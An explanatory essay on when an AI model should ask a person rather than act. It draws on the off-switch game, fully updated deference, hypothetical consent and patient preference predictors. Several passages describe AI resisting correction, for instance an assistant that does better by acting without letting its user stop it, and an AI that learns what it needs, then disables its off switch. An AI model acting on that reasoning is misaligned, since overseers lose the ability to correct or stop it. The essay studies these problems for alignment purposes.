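Here U is how good an option would be for Ana, and E is the average over everything the assistant thinks possible. The first term is the average result if the assistant learned U and then took the best option. The second is the best average result it can get by acting now.

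The formula is suitable when Ana has a definite preference that the assistant doesn't know. Suppose accepting the job is worth +10 if she would want it on reflection and −10 if she wouldn't, and declining is worth 0. If the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she would want it, accepting has an average value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it asked first, it would accept only if she wanted the job, for an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so asking is worth 2 more than accepting without asking.

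| Probability that she would want the job | Average if the assistant acts now | Average if it asks first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Questions also interrupt people. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.5 for Ana, the assistant should ask when its probability is 0.8 but not when it is 0.99. The formula already accounts for stakes and reversibility, because both affect how much Ana would lose from a mistake. If she would lose 100 instead of 10 from a wrong acceptance, asking would be worth 1 even at 0.99. If she could easily withdraw an acceptance, so that she would lose only 1, asking at 0.8 would be worth just 0.2.

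A confident model stops asking, which is safe only if its confidence is justified. If the model puts its probability of being right at 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time in such cases, it will skip a question because it estimates the question's value at 0.1, when the actual value is 2.

### The off switch as a question

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why a machine might let people turn it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

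A human who never makes mistakes will press the switch exactly when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is then the smaller of these two numbers:

- the probability that U is positive, times its average size when positive
- the probability that U is negative, times the average loss when negative.

With Ana's numbers and a probability of 0.8, these are 8 and 2, so the incentive is 2. This is again the value of asking, because a person deciding whether to press an off switch is answering a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. It shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain which it is.

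The result also depends on the human's reliability. If people pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield U or 0 at random, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing whichever looked better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

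Ana is far more reliable than a toddler, but suppose she gives the right answer only 90% of the time and the assistant must do as she says. When the assistant is 80% sure that acting is right, asking gives an average of 7 and acting alone gives 6. When it is 99% sure, asking gives 8.9 and acting alone gives 9.8. The two are equal at 90%, which is Ana's reliability. Above that, the assistant gets a higher average by acting without giving her the chance to stop it.

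Treating Ana's answer as evidence instead of an order doesn't help much. If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.99 that accepting is right, a no from her lowers it only to about 0.92, and the assistant still accepts. Since it would accept whatever she said, asking her is useless.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when a person is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that obeys. This supports overruling Ana only if the assistant knows her preferences better than she does, and its main evidence for that is its own estimate of them.

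### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, raised a further difficulty that it calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction as long as they know something it doesn't. But it may do better to stay on, learn what they know, and then act without them than to let them switch it off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist correction now.

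*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to persuade it to shut down by pointing out only they know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and no longer needs them. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted that an agent with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn the information, and only then decide what to do.

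Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, debated the problem with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell replied that people might also want to forbid an AI from staying on to observe, so an uncertain AI should ask about that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that an AI could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. If its final picture of what people want were only slightly wrong, he said, people would probably still be much better off than without its help.

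Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop looking for evidence, even if it is still uncertain, once the benefit of more evidence no longer justifies gathering it. It will then act on the average of the possibilities that remain. He expects that, under any learning rule people can currently write down, this average would be far from what they value. The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI could end up with a badly wrong picture of human values that people couldn't correct.

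Both were discussing an AI powerful enough to resist people. Ana can simply close her assistant, but a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose the assistant is about to send the letter on Friday morning when she tells it to stop. If it didn't expect this, her objection is strong evidence against sending it. But it may have predicted on Wednesday that she would panic on Friday and be glad of the job by spring. On this calculation, it learns nothing new from her objection and keeps its estimate, so the better it knows her, the less her protests affect it.

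A developer who wants the assistant to stop anyway needs a separate rule. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh a shutdown instruction. They think this works for shutdown because the instruction is clear, but would be much harder for broader requirements. For example, a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every journey carries a small risk of killing someone.

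### When Ana has no answer to give

If Ana has no ranking but the assistant assumes she does, it miscalculates the value of asking in a different way. With more weight on her career, she scores staying at 6 and the job at 8. With more weight on her father, she scores staying at 7 and the job at 5. Suppose the assistant treats these as two equally likely theories about a single hidden preference. Both options then average 6.5. If the assistant could learn which theory was true, it would choose the job for 8 or staying for 7, an average of 7.5. Asking therefore seems to be worth 1.

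The assistant asks, and Ana says truthfully that both views seem reasonable and she can't choose. Her answer makes neither theory more likely. The formula still gives a value of 1, so the assistant could keep asking every hour until Friday.

The fault is that E[max U] assumes her answer will reveal U. A more careful calculation uses the answers she might really give:

value of asking = E[max E[U | answer]] − max E[U].

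For each possible answer, the assistant works out the best it could do after hearing it, then averages over the answers. If Ana can only say "I can't choose", and that answer changes none of the assistant's probabilities, asking has no value. The assistant stops bothering her, which is an improvement, but it then takes the option with the highest average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is standard, because an agent that can't learn any more about its goal behaves exactly as if its goal were the average of the possible goals.

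Now the new employer adds 1,000 to the salary. The job's scores rise to 8.1 and 5.1, which average 6.6. The average for staying is still 6.5, so the assistant sends the acceptance letter. If Ana's present employer had offered the 1,000 instead, the assistant would have declined the job. Either way, a small bonus decides where she lives, although she has said that the bonus doesn't settle the question. Even a much smaller bonus would have had the same effect, so anyone who knew how the assistant worked could use one to control the decision.

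The averages also depend on arbitrary units. Doubling all the career scores doesn't change how the options rank on career, but it puts the job ahead of staying on average, even though nothing about Ana has changed.

The assistant averaged Ana's two views as if she held only one of them and it didn't know which. Averaging would be reasonable in that case, but Ana holds both views at the same time, so the average doesn't represent anything she wants. One could still fairly defend the result as harmless, since she doesn't think the job is worse than staying.

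### Acting only where the rankings agree

A more cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every *admissible ranking* (every complete ranking consistent with what Ana has settled) favours the act. The bonus is then not enough for the assistant to act, because staying is still better on some of these rankings. The assistant can still show her the unread message about working from home, correct a mistake in the draft, and make sure the letter mentions the higher salary. It can also rule out any plan that leaves her father without help.

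The rule is less helpful for deciding which options to show her. Benavoli and colleagues describe two ways to make a shortlist when someone has several utility functions. One keeps every option that no other option beats on all of the functions. The other keeps only options that score highest on at least one. Suppose Ana could take the job and spend every weekend with her father, and that this scores 6.4 on both functions. The first method keeps this option because neither staying nor moving full-time beats it on both functions, while the second drops it because it scores highest on neither. An assistant drawing up a list for someone who is torn should probably use the first method, since they might welcome a compromise.

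With these scores, not every ranking favours asking the employer for another week. If Ana is equally likely to take the job or stay after the extra week, the extension averages 7 on the first function and 6 on the second. Letting the offer lapse scores 6 and 7. The extension does worse on the second function, which gives more weight to her father, because it might lead her to leave him.

The scores so far measure only how Ana's life goes in each city. If she also values making the decision herself, and this adds at least one point to both scores for the extension, then the extension beats both accepting the offer and letting it lapse. Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open, like most advice of this kind, seems to assume that people value making their own decisions. Ana probably does, but the assistant should learn this from her, because some people would give something up to have a decision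 over with.

Requiring every ranking to agree before the assistant acts fails when Ana's job offer expires at five o'clock on Friday. Not every ranking favours accepting, so the assistant lets the offer lapse, even though not every ranking favours staying either. If the employer's form had treated silence as acceptance, the same rule would have sent Ana to the other city. The outcome would depend on the form's wording, while her preferences would be the same in both cases.

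### A game for people who can't compare

Benavoli and colleagues built this kind of rule into a version of the off-switch game. The human first sends the robot a record of her choices, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants. It can then carry out a new plan immediately, leave the existing plan in place, or hand the decision to her. In their example, the robot helps a customer-service worker decide whether to refund someone straight away or ask for the product back.

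They begin with a person who can rank everything. If she never makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain about her preferences, handing her the decision is always optimal. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about her preferences, handing her the decision is never optimal. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 choices that included errors. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never handed over the decision, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

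If handing over to the person has any downside for her, a robot that is certain of her preferences will never do it, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep supervising a robot shouldn't penalise it for sending messages. But they also warn that a robot that chooses suggestions by how likely the person is to accept them, not by how much they would help, will tend to send a lot of messages. They call this the "corporate" strategy, because companies that charge by use earn more from it.

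They then give the person several utility functions and let her say that she can't compare two options. The robot now has a set of scores for each action, and one action beats another only by dominating it. If the person makes no mistakes, no action dominates handing the decision to her, which fixes the problem caused by forced choices.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the game, a person who gets the decision keeps the existing plan unless the new one is better. Handing Ana the decision and leaving things alone therefore both lead to staying, which scores 6 and 7. Accepting the job for her scores 8 and 5. None of these options dominates another, so the dominance rule allows the robot to hand over the decision but also allows it to accept the job. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by adding that a robot takes no action when its options are incomparable. This is a sensible precaution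 for most of the week, but on Friday afternoon it favours whatever happens by default.

### CEV's rule against guessing

Under CEV, a young AI that finds someone's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

The word "coherent" in the proposal's name has misled people. Yudkowsky later explained that it limits the AI to acting only on the parts of someone's extrapolated wishes that fit together, and was never a prediction that all of them would. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, he wants the AI to keep acceptable routes open and "not try to decide itself". According to Arbital, if a method of extrapolation finds no agreement anywhere, even on whether people want to avoid being killed, the method is probably at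 fault.

Ana's assistant should consult Ana. A programmer can repair a faulty model but has no more authority than the assistant to choose her city. Shutting down would not help much either, because it would leave her without anyone to sort her mail in a difficult week, and the offer would still lapse on Friday. According to Arbital, refusing to deal with someone because their preferences are incoherent is unhelpful.

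A second rule, from Yudkowsky's cheesecake example, is that an AI needs more evidence to bring something about than to prevent it. The more specific the future an AI steers towards, the more agreement it needs, but it needs less to rule out a specific disaster. This rule works well for Ana on Tuesday night, when a 60% chance that she would regret the letter is a good reason to hold it until morning.

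The difference makes sense because preventing one outcome usually leaves many others open. At 4:55 on Friday only two outcomes are left, and preventing one brings about the other, so holding the letter needs as much support as sending it.

### Machines that recognise hard choices

Chang wants machines to identify hard choices and pass them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she rejects using technology only to aid human decisions. Algorithms already decide which news people read and whether they can get a mortgage, and she expects them to make more such decisions. She therefore wants these algorithms to recognise when two options are on a par. In her *Cherwell* interview, she accepted that redesigning AI systems to do this would be expensive, but called it necessary for alignment.

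*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project to build such systems. In recruitment, for instance, the system would rank most candidates itself and flag a hard choice between two of them. The hiring committee would then clarify which values mattered most, and its answer would affect both that decision and how the system treats later candidates. The team is also working on an app for personal decisions that would identify whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values involved, and draw out commitments that could resolve it. This is an early one-year project with simplified models, so it hasn't yet shown that a machine can recognise hard choices in ordinary life.

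In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that commitment can help robots. On Chang's account, a person can create a new reason by committing to an option. Robots lack this power because they have no will or personal authority behind their choices. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but this doesn't give anyone a reason the way a promise does.

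The designers can't commit in advance either. If they program a robot always to prefer P to R, it won't recognise that choice as hard, and it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. The designers also lack the standing to commit for someone else. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to the designer of a faulty voting machine, who has power over the result but has not cast anyone's vote. Users can adjust a robot's settings to match their values, but those values may conflict in a situation they didn't foresee. A delivery robot could then stop and phone its user, but that would make it less autonomous.

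This objection applies to letting the assistant commit for Ana, which Chang also rejects. The phone call is close to what Chang proposes. Losing some autonomy matters little when the decision is about where to live, and the assistant can help by setting out the two lives side by side. But the proposal still needs to cover what the assistant should do on Friday if Ana hasn't replied, or has replied only that she still can't choose. The assistant also needs to notice how she decided. If she only drifts into staying, she hasn't committed to anything. An assistant that recorded this as a commitment to her father might start filtering out every future job in another city.

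Another difficulty is that a week of mail involves many choices with no best answer, such as whether to open a reply with thanks or with an apology for the delay. If the assistant flagged all of them, Ana would soon stop reading the flags, including the one about the job.

### Picking

People deal with most choices of this kind by just taking something. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, which rests on a preference, from *picking*. A shopper who wants soup and faces a shelf of identical tins has no reason to take one rather than another. But they would rather have any of the tins than none, so they pick one without waiting for a reason.

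The tins are exactly equal, so that example doesn't directly cover options that a person can't rank. Suppose Ana needs a train to visit the other city. One leaves earlier and the other has a quieter carriage, and a discount of 1 on either wouldn't settle it. Chang objects to tossing a coin between such options, but she allows that there can be outside reasons to do so, such as saving time. Saving time is a very good reason when the choice is between two trains. Even if Ana had a hidden preference worth 0.1, finding it would not make up for the 0.5 she would lose by being interrupted.

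Laitinen and Sahlgren consider a wider use of picking, in which a robot treats all the options in a hard choice as good enough, flips a coin and moves on. They think this deserves a closer look, but warn that the robot must first be able to tell which choices are hard in this way. Mistakes about this are most dangerous when the stakes are high. If the assistant wrongly concludes that Ana can't rank two trains, she may have a slightly noisier journey, but the same mistake about two cities could leave her in the one she would have rejected.

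Small picks can also add up. An assistant that always broke ties in favour of the cheaper option would gradually give Ana a cheaper life than she might have wanted. Picking at random avoids this bias. The assistant should also check each pick against its record of refused offers. It should label each one as its own pick, because a later model trained on the results might otherwise learn that Ana prefers early trains.

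### Friday at five

The assistant can help most before the deadline. On Wednesday it can put the message about working from home where she will see it and draft both an acceptance and a refusal. It can also ask what she would like it to do if it can't reach her on Friday afternoon. She may be able to answer that even though she can't choose a city. For example, she might be sure that nobody should accept a job in her name while she is away. The assistant would then have an actual instruction from her, which is a better basis for its decision than hypothetical consent, meaning agreement she hasn't given but would give under stated conditions.

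On Thursday Ana is at the doctor's with her father, so the assistant has little reason to ask again until she gets back, but by Friday lunchtime it has good reason to. It should tell her plainly that the offer will lapse if she does nothing, since people can mistake silence for a way of keeping both options.

If Ana doesn't reply and has left no instruction, the assistant could ask the employer for more time, provided it has reason to think she would rather decide for herself. If the employer refuses, none of these rules leads to a neutral choice. There is still some reason not to send the letter, because sending it would tell the employer that Ana had agreed when she hadn't. Letting the offer lapse also settles the matter, but without misrepresenting her. This concern for honesty would apply even if the other city suited her just as well.

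| Situation | Stakes | Can she undo it? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has good evidence of what she wants, such as tomorrow's train times | Low | Yes | Act |
| Every admissible ranking favours the step, such as showing her the unread message | Any | Yes | Act |
| Every admissible ranking favours the step, but it commits her, such as accepting after a very large raise | High | Hardly | Ask her to confirm |
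| She probably has a preference, but the assistant doesn't know it | High | Hardly | Ask |
| She is undecided, and more facts or time may help | High | Both options are still open | Wait, and give her the facts |
| She can't rank the options, and the deadline is close | High | Hardly | Ask, and explain what silence will do |
| She can't rank the options, and nobody can reach her | High | Hardly | Act on any instruction she left; otherwise ask for more time |
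| She can't rank the options, such as two trains | Low | It hardly matters | Pick at random, and record it as a pick |
| She tells it to stop | Any | Usually | Wait, even if it predicted the objection |

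## Whether predicted agreement can replace the person's own answer

If Ana's assistant stops whenever she tells it to, she will sometimes miss something she would want on reflection. The usual reason for stopping is that the assistant may have misjudged her. But suppose that by Thursday it has correctly worked out that Ana, with all the facts and enough time, would take the job. She hasn't reached that view herself, and she may not by Friday. To justify sending the letter, the assistant would have to rely on her hypothetical consent, and philosophers disagree about whether agreement that nobody has given can justify anything.

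### A contract that nobody made

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would have agreed to throw it in if asked before the game, but that doesn't bind him now. Mentioning that he would have agreed is only a way of pointing out that throwing the hand in is fair, which is the real argument for doing it.

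In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This case is a weaker objection to Ana's assistant, because the man would have sold when he knew less than he does now, whereas the idealised Ana knows more than the real one. The poker case applies directly. If the assistant tells Ana that she would agree to take the job, its real argument is whatever would persuade her, such as working from home two days a week, and it can give her that reason instead.

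Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to hypothetical consent before defending it in some cases. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add no justification of its own. Suppose the assistant may send the letter because Ana would agree, and she would agree because the job suits her. Then the fact that the job suits her justifies sending the letter, and her imagined agreement is only a by-product. Her imagined agreement could still serve as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking what Jesus would do, which can help a believer find the right action but doesn't make it right.

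Yudkowsky's rule for friends was that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He added that he would not believe "a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition when Fred himself protests". Perfect prediction would address his worry that people predict each other badly, but not his worry that they are too ready to interfere. The assistant's maker would have a motive to find that Ana agreed if it earned a fee from her new employer. Ana couldn't check the finding, because on Friday she would have no way to tell whether the prediction was correct or just convenient for the maker.

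### The bridge and the transfusion

Hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases. In one of Enoch's examples, an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion to live. Doctors normally need consent for this, and she can't give it, but she surely would if she were awake. In another, which he adapts from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. You share no language, and the interpreter will take time to arrive, so you hold the person back by force. This seems permissible, even though the person is actively refusing.

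Enoch explains such cases by separating two things people value about running their own lives: *sovereignty*, which is having the final say, and *nonalienation*, which is living in a way that fits your own deepest commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can meet the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty. If the transfusion fits what the patient cares about most, it doesn't alienate her from her commitments, but she still hasn't had the final say.

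This explains why the two cases are easier than Ana's. The unconscious patient can't exercise the final say, so the doctors aren't taking it from her. The person at the bridge loses it for a few minutes, until the interpreter arrives. Holding Ana's late-night letter until morning is like holding that person back from the bridge, but sending it would take the final say from her while she could use it.

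Dworkin also makes an exception for an unconscious, bleeding man. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify it even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. Dworkin reasons that the man's will was inclined towards the decision when the doctor made it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. This exception covers the answer the man would have given at the time, not one he would have given after a month's reflection.

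An assistant might predict that Ana would say yes if it asked her now, in which case it can quickly ask her and confirm this. Or it might predict that she would say no now but yes after reflecting. Dworkin's exception doesn't support sending the letter in the second case, because her will is inclined against it. Yet cases like this are the reason to train on considered preferences, since a model that predicted only people's immediate answers would be predicting their momentary choices.

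A serious argument for letting the assistant decide is that it might choose better than the person would. Suppose that 80 of 100 people in Ana's position would choose the city they would want on reflection, while the assistant would choose that city for 95 of them. Always leaving the decision to them would then leave 15 more people in the wrong city, some for years. Someone who regretted the move every day would take little comfort in having had the final say. Yudkowsky's genie, which warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it, is an extreme version of the same worry.

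But an assistant that knows why those 15 people are making a mistake can usually tell them. Many would then change their minds, and the assistant would have their actual consent. The hard cases are people who hear the explanation and still disagree, and people who agree with it but act otherwise. The gambler who wants his betting account reopened at midnight already knows what his assistant would tell him. If he had told it in advance to make him wait, it could rely on that instruction instead of predicted consent. Acting on predicted consent alone seems most defensible when there is no time to explain, the harm would be grave, and the action, unlike sending an acceptance letter, leaves the person free to decide later.

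### When there is no agreement to predict

Now suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Ana would still be unable to rank the two cities after all the reflection she could do. The idealised Ana then agrees neither that the assistant should accept the job for her nor that it should let the offer lapse.

The idealised Ana might accept either city, since she thinks neither is worse, and still strongly object to the assistant's choosing one. Being content with an outcome is different from agreeing that someone else may bring it about. A couple torn between two houses may be content with either, but their estate agent still can't sign for one on their behalf.

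Her later approval wouldn't help the assistant decide, because she might be equally glad of either choice. Enoch's idea of nonalienation doesn't help it choose between the two cities either, because each fits some of her deepest commitments. That leaves her having the final say, which on his account hypothetical consent can't replace.

The objection that hypothetical consent adds no justification also helps explain why Ana's actual answer matters. When her reasons clearly favour one city, they can justify choosing it without her imagined agreement. When they favour neither, they don't justify choosing a city for her, but her own decision can settle the matter. A person's answer is therefore most valuable when her reasons give a model the least basis for predicting it. Chang would add that by committing to a city, Ana also creates a new reason for choosing it.

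An undecided person can still have definite views about how to proceed. Ana, for example, may not know which city to choose but still want to ask the employer for another week. If the assistant correctly predicts this, it has agreement to rely on for making that request, but not for choosing either city. If Ana is reachable, though, she can confirm the prediction in one word.

### Patients who cannot answer

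Doctors often have to act for patients who can't answer, such as someone in a coma who has left no *advance directive*, a document stating which treatments they would want. In many places, a relative or another *surrogate* then decides under the standard of *substituted judgement*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the surrogate should follow the answer. Better predictions help answer the factual question, but they don't show that the surrogate should follow the answer.

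Relatives aren't very good at predicting a patient's answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on questions about dementia (58%). Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin.

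Talking beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate either. *I Wish I Knew* reports that the only apparent effect of talking was to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Relatives who have had the conversation may therefore feel surer of their guesses without guessing better. An assistant that has interviewed Ana for two hours could become overconfident in the same way about her father's care.

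Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on American public opinion. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was as accurate as the surrogates, though it used no information about the individual patient.

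*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces how the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this approach into a formal proposal in 2014, for a predictor that would use traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what similar people want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on one person's emails, health records, interviews, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts, ideally with permission given in advance. Doctors would describe the medical situation, and the model would predict the person's choice.

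The model could also provide reasons that people can check. In an example from *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), the model finds a 1990 email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to weigh such evidence with everything else they know, and in most settings would not leave the decision to the P4 alone.

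As of April 2026 they had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype, but others had tested parts of the idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, helped develop this predictor. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 treatment choices by each of 50 synthetic patients and asked it to predict 20 more. They had built these patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* is a "co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from a series of scenarios and suggests treatments.

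| Predictor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Patients' answers in 16 studies | About 68% correct |
| Rule based on public opinion | An easier selection of the same scenarios | 78.5% correct (surrogates 78.4%) |
| Machine-learning models | Resuscitation preferences in the Swiss survey | Up to 70.6% correct |
| GPT-4 | New choices by synthetic patients | 70.5% correct |
| Singapore prototype | Agreement between participants and the system | 86.7% |

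The tests used different questions, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The Swiss result is the best evidence that a model can outdo relatives, because all three models in that study predicted people's resuscitation preferences better than their partners did. The Singapore figure is harder to interpret because the team doesn't report the number of participants, and people may agree with a suggestion partly because the system made it.

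None of these tests can check a prediction with a patient who can no longer decide. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may answer differently from before, because the illness has changed them. Researchers therefore mostly test predictors by asking people who can still decide about imagined situations, and those answers may not be settled. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

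Unsettled views also limit how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose 30% of patients have no view about a treatment and pick yes or no at random when surveyed. A predictor that is always right about the other patients would then be right about 70% + 15% = 85% of the time. A developer might spend years trying to eliminate the remaining 15% error rate, even though no fact about the undecided patients could predict their answers.

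### Patients who had no view

An experiment with cancer patients in China suggests that such people may be common. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* compared forms on which one goal of care was already selected with forms that had no default. 66.0% of patients chose to extend life when that was the default, but only 32.6% did when the default was comfort. Even the two forms without a default differed, at 58.1% and 37.2%. The study concludes that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment. That is a little too strong, because some of them may have taken the default as a doctor's advice, which a person with a weak preference could reasonably follow. Still, a P4 trained on the completed forms would learn the defaults along with the patients' values.

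If a patient never formed a view, the P4 can't recover one. Starke and Jox worried that a language model might then fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the personal data affects the model. That is a good reply when the personal data contains the patient's view, but giving that data more weight can't supply a view it doesn't contain. A confident answer would then be a guess about people in general, presented as the patient's own wish.

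*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a similar point as a dilemma. If a patient left clear evidence of what they wanted, people can read it without a P4, and if they didn't, a P4 has too little to work with. This overlooks cases where the evidence is scattered through thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But a P4 does have too little to work with when the patient never had a view.

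Doctors and relatives can then turn to the other main standard, the patient's *best interests*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes this as choosing what most promotes the patient's overall well-being. The standard works if one treatment is clearly better. But as Earp and colleagues note, often no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. If the patient never weighed the two, neither standard settles the choice.

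Someone still has to make the decision, and people care who does. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Families have the authority to decide because the patient can't speak, and Ana's assistant has no such authority.

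A predictor may be more useful while the person can still decide. Some commentators on the P4 suggest using it to fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would correct and approve. The Singapore system also flags tensions between a person's values, such as wanting a long life but not wanting to burden the family. Someone who had never noticed the conflict could think about it, or name a relative to decide. Either way, doctors would later be following a decision the person had actually made.

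### What a question does to the answer

Ana can speak for herself, but her answer is also a momentary choice. She would probably say yes on Tuesday night and no on Wednesday after dinner with her father. An assistant that can choose when to ask can therefore often determine her answer, even if it always does as she says.

An AI can affect a person's answer through the order and wording of its questions. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation", meaning that a question can change the preference it is meant to discover. They cite experiments in which people who had to choose between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

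Undecided people are especially easy to influence by asking them what they prefer. Suppose the assistant asks Ana on Wednesday which way she is leaning, and she says "the job, I suppose" because she feels she should say something. By Thursday she may lean towards the job more strongly, partly because she said so. If the assistant asks again, her second answer will seem to confirm the first.

Kanwal and Tran don't conclude that an assistant should avoid influencing people, which they think is impossible. They propose limits on it instead. Let θ be a person's preferences at time t, π the assistant's way of behaving, and π₀ some baseline behaviour. The influence at time t is the distance between the preferences one would expect under each:

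Δ(t) = d(E[θ | π], E[θ | π₀]).

The assistant must keep Δ(t) below a fixed limit at every step, and its sum over all steps below a second limit. Suppose Ana's leaning is measured from −1 (sure to stay) to +1 (sure to go), with 0 for undecided. If she would be at 0 on Thursday under the baseline but at 0.2 after the assistant's question, the question has an influence of 0.2. With a per-step limit of 0.1, the assistant would have to ask in another way.

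The baseline is hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some cases and, in education, what a human tutor would do. But Ana's mail has to arrive in some order, and any order may affect her. The formula can also miss a large influence because it compares averages. Suppose a question pushes Ana into taking a side, and she is equally likely to end at +1 or −1 depending on her mood. The average is still 0, so the measured influence is zero, even though the question ended her indecision either way. A developer who wanted to protect undecided people would have to compare the whole range of likely results.

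A question can change Ana's mind without wronging her. A friend who asks what she would miss most in each city may help her form a preference she endorses for years. The assistant can leave more of the preference for her to form by asking open questions before it offers options, describing the options in both orders, and accepting "I can't choose" as an answer. It should also not treat a passing remark as her position. These precautions reduce its influence on her but can't make its questions neutral.

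### How often agents ask, and how people answer

By 2026, AI agents were asking people questions on a large scale, mostly about software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of its own stops:

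| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

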